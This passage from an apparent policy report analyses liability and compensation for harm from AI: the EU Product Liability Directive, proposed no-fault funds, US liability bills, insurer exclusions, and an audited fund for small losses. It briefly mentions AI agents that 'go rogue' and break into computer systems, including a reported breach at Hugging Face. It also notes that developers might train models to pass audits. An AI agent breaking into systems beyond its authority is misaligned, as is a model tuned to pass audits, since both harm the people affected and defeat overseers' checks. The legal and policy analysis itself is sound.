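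American courts can order a developer to hand over such records once a lawsuit has begun. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to stop erasing deleted chats, and the order remained in force until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. A sample that large could show how often a model gives dangerous advice. But the users who had those conversations were not parties to the case, and few injured people could afford the experts needed to analyse so many records.

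Requiring companies to publish what they know is a cheaper way to gather evidence. From July 2027, California's chatbot law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This will add another measure of frequency but no information about what happened to the users.

### What European law changes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Models on sale by that date stay under rules from 1985. Lawyers will very likely dispute which updates turn an old model into a new product.

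Under the directive, if a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

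Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. Where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Sundaraparipurnan and Potkewitz, 2024) summarises the European Commission's 2022 proposal, which already included them.

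How much this helps will vary by country. In Germany, a judge normally has to be firmly convinced of a fact, so lowering the standard to "likely" helps claimants significantly. Irish courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, so the change may help less there. A claimant whose only evidence is an attributable fraction of 23 percent would probably lose in both countries, because a 23 percent chance that the model caused the harm isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense. The disclosure rules could help such a claimant more if the developer's records show that heavy users face a much higher risk.

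The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so a user who pays a $100 tax penalty, loses money to a cloned voice or has their data leaked has to rely on other laws. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

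The proposed AI Liability Directive would have filled part of the gap. The Commission published it in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed that a company's fault led to an AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm, so the families of people who had breakdowns would have faced the same difficulty. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Tran reads both directives as an official admission that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage over evidence. The directive that did become law leaves out most small losses.

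The table below compares the routes for someone who blames a model for a serious injury. The row on state lawsuits shows what the state has to prove.

| Route | Fault or defect | General causation | Specific causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Carelessness | Must prove | More likely than not |
| American product liability claim | A defect | Must prove | More likely than not |
| Claim under the new EU directive | A defect, which the court may presume | Must prove, unless the court presumes the causal link | National standard of proof, or "likely" if proof is excessively difficult |
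| Class action | As in an individual claim | Once for the whole group | For each member, unless a settlement uses a formula |
| Market-share claim | Carelessness or a defect | Must prove | That this kind of product caused the injury, but not whose |
| State lawsuit over deception | A misleading statement | Usually not needed | Usually not needed |
| Fund with an injury table | None | Settled by the table | A listed injury within the set time |
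| Fund that pays in proportion | None | Settled when the fund chooses which illnesses to cover | A minimum probability, such as 20 percent |

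## Proposed funds and liability laws for AI

Researchers and legislators have proposed no-fault funds and new liability laws for AI. Most of the funds would pay for specific kinds of accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, and most of the laws concern catastrophes or AI agents that break into computer systems. Hardly any of these proposals would help a user who lost $100 by following a chatbot's tax advice.

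### Funds for self-driving cars

Pearl's 2019 law review article *Compensation at the Crossroads* proposed a federal fund for people injured or killed by fully autonomous vehicles. The fund would not cover cars that still need an attentive driver, because it would often be paying for the driver's mistake. It would also exclude property damage, because Pearl feared those claims would overwhelm the fund and ordinary car insurance usually covers them already.

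An injured person would send a short petition and medical records to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. They could accept the fund's offer and give up the right to sue the vehicle's makers, or reject it and go to court. Nobody could sue a participating manufacturer without first getting an offer.

The money would come from a tax on each vehicle, shared by buyer and seller. Pearl estimated the tax at $270 if 7.4 million vehicles were sold each year and $800 if 2.5 million were, but warned that the calculation was very rough. She assumed that the new cars would cause 94 percent fewer crashes, which would leave 2,100 of the 35,000 fatal crashes a year, but she counted only 1,050. She undercounted injuries in the same way. Correcting both errors raises the tax to about $530 or $1,580.

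This tax is flat, so a manufacturer would pay the same for a safe car as for a dangerous one. Pearl would address this by requiring participating manufacturers to share safety data with NHTSA and fix the problems the agency finds, in return for protection from lawsuits. That could work if the regulator knows what to ask for. But participation is voluntary, so a manufacturer that disliked an expensive demand could leave and face lawsuits instead.

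*Navigating the future*, a Brookings Institution proposal (Totaro and Raso 2025), suggests basing each company's contributions on the miles its vehicles drive. A company would pay more for a robotaxi that is on the road all day than for a car that sits in a garage. A company with half as many crashes per mile as another would pay the same rate. Totaro and Raso would exclude companies that deliberately break safety rules. They leave many other choices to Congress, including how to treat victims who were partly at fault.

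A vehicle crash happens at a specific time and place, and the vehicle's sensors record it, so a compensation fund would seldom have to investigate what caused an injury such as a broken leg. A fund for harms from chatbots would have to investigate causes much more often.

### Funds for other harms from AI

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a broader design, modelled on the schemes that repay savers when a bank fails. Their guarantee schemes would pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen, or that would be too costly or complicated to take to court. AI companies would have to join, because the riskiest companies would be the most eager to join a voluntary scheme. Riskier companies would pay more. Anyone who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

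Companies would also pay in advance, whereas the nuclear pool collects most of its money after an accident. A family with a claim against a bankrupt developer may recover very little, but a fund that already holds the money can pay. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists a bankruptcy filing by Character.AI among the news of October 2026.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi cite a widespread view that guarantee schemes should pay only for substantial losses, though they don't recommend a minimum. This could exclude a $100 tax penalty, which would otherwise seem to qualify because suing over it would cost far too much. They would also organise the schemes by sector, so the developer of a chatbot that gives tax, medical and legal advice might have to join three schemes, and officials would have to divide the chatbot's risk among them.

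Erdélyi and Erdélyi also want courts to count the social usefulness of AI, *U*, when they decide whether a developer was negligent. Leaving out a precaution would be negligent only if

*P* × *L* > *B* + *U*.

In the earlier example, a $2 million check on medical answers would prevent $3 million of expected harm. If a court put *U* at $1.5 million, the developer could lawfully skip the check. This seems a mistake, because people would still get the model's benefits with the check in place. If the check blocked some useful answers, that loss would already be part of its burden, *B*.

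In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran proposes that governments pay for harm from *regulatory sandboxes*, which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules. Claimants would have to show that an AI system caused their harm, but not that anyone was careless. Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises a trial shares responsibility for its risks. The company running the trial now usually bears those risks alone, and Utah's law expressly exempts the state from liability.

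Taxpayers would finance this fund, so it would not itself give companies any reason to prevent harm. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, argues that one rule can compensate victims while another deters carelessness, and would run the fund alongside strict liability. However, Tran leaves open whether the fund should replace lawsuits. If it did, companies would lose much of their incentive to be careful. The fund would also miss most harm from general purpose models, because hundreds of millions of people already use them outside any trial.

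Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* proposes a fund for patients injured by medical AI, modeled on the American vaccine fund. Sie thinks the fund should pay patients who can't show that anyone breached a duty to them, and that courts should not stretch the law to help them. The proposal covers AI in clinical care, such as software that reads X-rays, so it would probably not help someone at home who asked a chatbot about a lump.

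Tran also cites a 2019 article by Yoshikawa that proposes universal no-fault social insurance for personal injuries. Such a scheme could compensate someone for a broken leg without deciding whether AI caused it. New Zealand's fund, the closest existing example, covers accidents but generally not illness, so a scheme modeled on it would probably exclude most of the mental breakdowns that families blame on chatbots. It would also not cover a tax penalty, which is not a personal injury.

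| Fund | Proof required | Who pays | Lawsuits | Small losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars (Pearl's version) | Injury in a crash | Buyers and sellers, through a flat tax | Allowed if the victim rejects the offer | No |
| Self-driving cars (Brookings version) | Left to Congress | Manufacturers, perhaps by miles driven | Allowed for people who don't use the fund | No |
| Guarantee schemes | Harm that is unforeseeable or too hard to litigate | AI companies, in advance and by risk | Given up on accepting an award | Probably not |
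| Supervised trials | A causal link | Taxpayers | Continue, in Tran's main version | Possibly, but only from trials |
| Medical AI | Injury from medical AI, without fault | Not settled; the vaccine fund it copies uses a tax | Only for breaches of duty | No |

Only the guarantee schemes would both reach general purpose models already on sale and charge developers by risk.

### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

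American politicians have lately paid more attention to lawsuits than to compensation funds. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that go rogue. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflict over who would pay. *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation.

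Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks American courts already have a suitable rule in strict liability for activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. But courts usually apply this rule only to uncommon activities.

Law professor Gabriel Weil, of Weil and Arnold, made a similar argument in 2024 and proposed charging developers for risk as well as harm. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's systems and does $10 million of damage, and experts estimate that one such break-in in 10,000 would cause a $500 billion disaster. Each break-in then carries an additional expected loss of $50 million. No developer could pay for the disaster itself, so Weil would have the court add about $50 million in punitive damages to the $10 million, making the developer pay for the risk while it still has the money.

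This would give developers a much stronger reason to prevent disasters than ordinary damages do. But a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true probability were one in a million, the right addition would be $500,000. Courts would also have to award punitive damages when the developer had not acted maliciously or outrageously, which American law rarely allows.

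The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that this non-profit organisation wrote for state legislatures and published in July 2026. It would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths,
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people,
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or
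- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

The bill would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They could not argue in their defense that the model had acted on its own. Victims could sue alone or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and developers could not require arbitration in their terms of use.

Deaths and injuries would count even if they happened separately over 12 months, so the bill could reach some diffuse harm. If a court accepted mental health crises as substantial illnesses, the developer of the hypothetical chatbot that causes 3,000 of them a year would be far above the threshold of 500. But the bill doesn't relax the requirement to prove specific causation, so each family would probably still lose. A state attorney general could have more success seeking the civil penalties that the bill also allows,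 because a court might accept statistical evidence for those.

The threshold also creates an odd incentive. A developer whose model injures 600 people a year would escape the bill by preventing 101 of those injuries, and preventing more would save it nothing further under the bill. Developers would still face ordinary negligence claims, which softens the effect. The tax losses of $50 million a year are too small to count, and they are not property damage in the usual sense.

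The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), would define when a powerful model is legally defective. That could help families like those suing OpenAI with their product liability claims.

Members of Congress have made three proposals. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, as National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. A company that only deployed the model could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. The bill also has a section on contracts that unfairly limit liability (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*).

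Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the bill on hacking by AI agents, which Graham reports would create criminal and civil liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for people to sue a developer whose agent harmed them. Her announcement, excerpted by Targeted News Service, calls the text a discussion draft.

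| Proposal | Whom it would help most | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Victims of catastrophes | Model text for states, July 2026 |
| Frontier AI Products Liability Act | People injured by defective models | Model text for states, July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | People and businesses harmed by AI products | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Victims of hacking by AI agents | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026 |
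| CLAIM Act | People harmed by AI agents | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

All five proposals would help people who have a claim worth bringing, but none would make a $100 claim worth bringing on its own. The AI LEAD Act comes closest because it would let both states and individuals sue under federal law.

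### Objections to strict liability

Kahn reports three objections to applying strict liability to AI: it might not work, it could curtail open models, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release. This is plausible when a developer can afford to pay for the harm. But the institute's catastrophe bill concerns losses that could exceed a developer's assets, and it doesn't require developers to carry insurance. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell enough of it.

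The Institute for Law & AI supports strict liability for developers and some deployers when criminals use AI to attack infrastructure or make weapons, because the attackers usually can't pay their victims. This makes sense where developers can detect and block such uses.

Open models are harder to deal with because the developer cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw a dangerous version. The catastrophe bill would make their developers liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe, including one involving a modified copy. A developer that earns nothing from a free model might stop releasing it.

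Supporters can reply that a developer unwilling to pay for a model's expected harm probably shouldn't release it. This argument is strong for ordinary products, because the seller also collects much of the benefit, but the developer of a free model collects very little. Strict liability could persuade that developer to withdraw a model even if it causes $10 million of harm a year and gives its users $100 million of benefit. A government could subsidise useful open models instead of excusing their developers from liability, though officials would have to choose which models to fund.

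According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop those that didn't comply. That might work against a company that sells its model to Americans, but it would do little about a model file that people have already copied thousands of times.

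The objection about markets is that making developers liable for their customers' products could reduce competition, because a developer can supervise its own products more easily than its customers' products. If a developer licenses a model to a firm that sells a tax app, and the developer has to pay for the app's errors, it may stop supplying the firm and sell tax advice itself. Users would then have fewer companies to choose from.

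A contract could require a business that deploys a model to pay for errors the business caused. The catastrophe bill doesn't allow such contracts for liability under the bill, because the Future of Life Institute thinks developers use them to push costs onto businesses that can't test the underlying model. The developer could still charge careless customers more or refuse to supply them. For smaller harms, the AI LEAD Act has a better balance, since it would hold deployers responsible if they misused a system or changed it without permission.

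### Insurers' exclusions and a federal backstop

Several of these proposals would work better if companies could buy insurance, but insurers have been moving toward excluding AI claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some business policies, which would apply to almost any claim connected with AI.

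Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI. They depend on most customers not making claims at the same time, and a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. They also have few past losses to base prices on. The exclusions matter most for small firms that build on other companies' models. If a tax app's users win $5 million from a firm that has $200,000 in the bank and a policy that excludes AI, most of them will go unpaid.

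CSIS proposes a database of AI incidents to help insurers estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. It also proposes a federal backstop, introduced in stages, under which the government would pay part of the largest losses. Under the US backstop for terrorism insurance, for example, each insurer pays losses up to a deductible, and the government covers 80 percent of the losses above it.

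Suppose a similar scheme covered AI and a faulty model cost one insurer's customers $1 billion. With a deductible of $200 million, the insurer would pay $360 million and the government $640 million. The insurer could sell more cover, but it would have less reason to inspect the model because it would bear only 20 cents of each dollar of loss above the deductible. The government could charge for its share according to risk, or reduce that share once the database had grown.

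The backstop would not help with small losses. The database might help if it included insurers' payments to businesses, but a chatbot user with a tax penalty rarely has insurance that covers it, so the database would still not include that loss.

### A fund for small losses, with courts for serious harm

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability that assigns blame, market incentives and quick relief for victims, and argues that the main task is to combine them. One possible combination would use a fund for small losses and keep the courts for serious harm. The design that follows is an analysis, not an existing proposal.

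The fund would cover financial losses of up to $5,000 if they were of a kind on a published list. A user who received a tax penalty after relying on a model's wrong answer would submit the conversation and the penalty notice, and the fund would presume that the answer caused the penalty. People could not sue over these losses unless the company had been reckless. Courts would still handle claims for deaths, serious injuries and larger losses.

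Companies would pay according to the harm they cause. The fund could not measure that harm by counting claims, because many people would never claim. Auditors would have to estimate it, by multiplying

*people who ask* × *share of wrong answers* × *share of those people who lose money* × *average loss*.

Suppose 10 million of a chatbot's 50 million users ask about tax deductions, 10 percent of them get a wrong answer, and half of those follow it and pay a $100 penalty. The developer's contribution equals the total loss of $50 million, as in the earlier example. Adding the $10 million check would halve that contribution, so the developer has good reason to add it even if few users claim.

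If 300,000 of the 500,000 victims (60 percent) file claims, about $67 per claim is left to pay for staff and audits. That is enough to pay a clerk to compare two documents, but not a lawyer to argue about them.

### Counting the harm from each developer

The share of wrong answers is the easiest part to measure. If auditors asked the chatbot 10,000 typical tax questions and 10 percent of the answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points, or $3 million of the $50 million. The questions would have to stay secret and change often, or developers would train their models to pass the test.

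Finding out how many people lose money is harder, because auditors would need surveys or tax records. If they assumed that half of the misinformed users paid a penalty when only a quarter did, the developer would pay $2 for every dollar of harm. It might then spend $15 million on a check that prevented only $12.5 million of losses.

Auditors would also have to allow for what people would have done without the chatbot. Some users would have made the same mistakes anyway, and the developer shouldn't pay for those. Others avoid mistakes because the chatbot corrects them. If the fund charged for every wrong answer and gave no credit for right ones, a developer might withdraw a free service that saved its users more than it cost them, or make the chatbot refuse all tax questions.

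This method has an advantage over lawsuits and ordinary funds because it can charge developers for losses that nobody notices. Auditors could test whether a chatbot recommends poor savings accounts, and the developer would pay for the estimated losses even if no user filed a claim. The fund could spend that money on audits or return it to all users.

Audits suit errors that a tester can reproduce, but they would be much less useful for a break-in by an AI agent. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Losses from such break-ins would be better left to the courts.

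### Companies that adapt a model, and models anyone can download

If a bank builds an assistant on another company's model, the fund has to decide which company to charge. The simplest rule is to charge the one that runs the service, in this case the bank, because it knows how many customers it has and can change what they see. The bank would then have a reason to choose a safer model and test it, and developers would compete to offer one. The bank could also negotiate a contract that requires the developer to pay for some of the errors.

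A small company might go out of business before it paid, so it would have to pay in advance. Auditing each small company would cost too much. At $1 of losses per user, an app with 20,000 users causes $20,000 of harm a year, which might be less than the cost of a single audit. The fund could instead charge these companies a fixed amount per user, based on the test results of the model they use. This charge would reward them for choosing a safe model but not for improving it, much as workers' compensation rates small employers less precisely than large ones.

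The same rule works for an open model that a company runs for its customers. It fails when people run the model on their own computers, since no company provides the service and nobody holds the logs. If other developers had to compensate victims of voice-cloning fraud, for example, they would pay for harm they couldn't prevent. Governments could use taxes to compensate these victims instead, as they already do for some victims of crime, but this would give the model's developer no reason to make it safer.

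### Keeping out false claims

A fund that pays claims based on two documents will attract fraud. Someone who made a mistake on a tax return could ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly until it gave the wrong answer, and then file a claim. The fund should get conversations directly from the company, with the user's permission, and accept only those that took place before the user submitted the return.

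Checking every claim thoroughly would cost more than it saved. If 5 percent of 300,000 claims for $100 each were false, the fund would lose $1.5 million, whereas spending an extra $50 on checking each claim would cost $15 million. The fund could instead investigate one claim in 20 at random and fine people who cheated. A fine of more than $1,900 would mean that cheaters lost money on average. Such a fine might frighten honest users, so the fund would have to reserve it for deliberate fraud.

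False claims would not raise any company's contribution, because auditors would set contributions separately from claims. Companies would therefore have less reason to dispute individual claims, which should keep hearings short.

### Where the combined design could fail

Someone who lost $6,000 would be over the fund's $5,000 limit and have to go to court, but would still struggle to find a lawyer. The fund could let them accept $5,000 and give up the rest. Legislators would also have to raise the limit with inflation, which they failed to do for the thresholds in no-fault motor insurance.

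The exception for recklessness could be too wide or too narrow. Every developer knows that its model sometimes gives wrong answers, so lawyers would describe almost any known error as reckless. A court might require evidence that the company knew of a specific, serious fault and ignored a cheap way to fix it. Even then, no individual would sue over $100, so the exception would be useless unless classes and states could sue despite the terms of use. Courts would also need to subtract the company's payments into the fund from any damages, or the company would pay twice for the same harm.

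Claims for serious injuries with uncertain causes would be no easier to prove than they are now. Legislators could require the fund's auditors to collect data on heavy users and share it with researchers, which would help claimants if those users faced a much higher risk. For smaller increases in risk, only proportional payment, like that for British nuclear workers, would compensate the people affected.

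Developers would lobby over the list of losses and challenge the auditors' estimates, because millions of dollars would depend on both. In the United States, they would probably also argue that a charge for wrong answers violates the First Amendment. If courts decide that a chatbot's output is protected speech, the fund might have to rely on a flat levy, and developers would lose most of their financial incentive to reduce errors.
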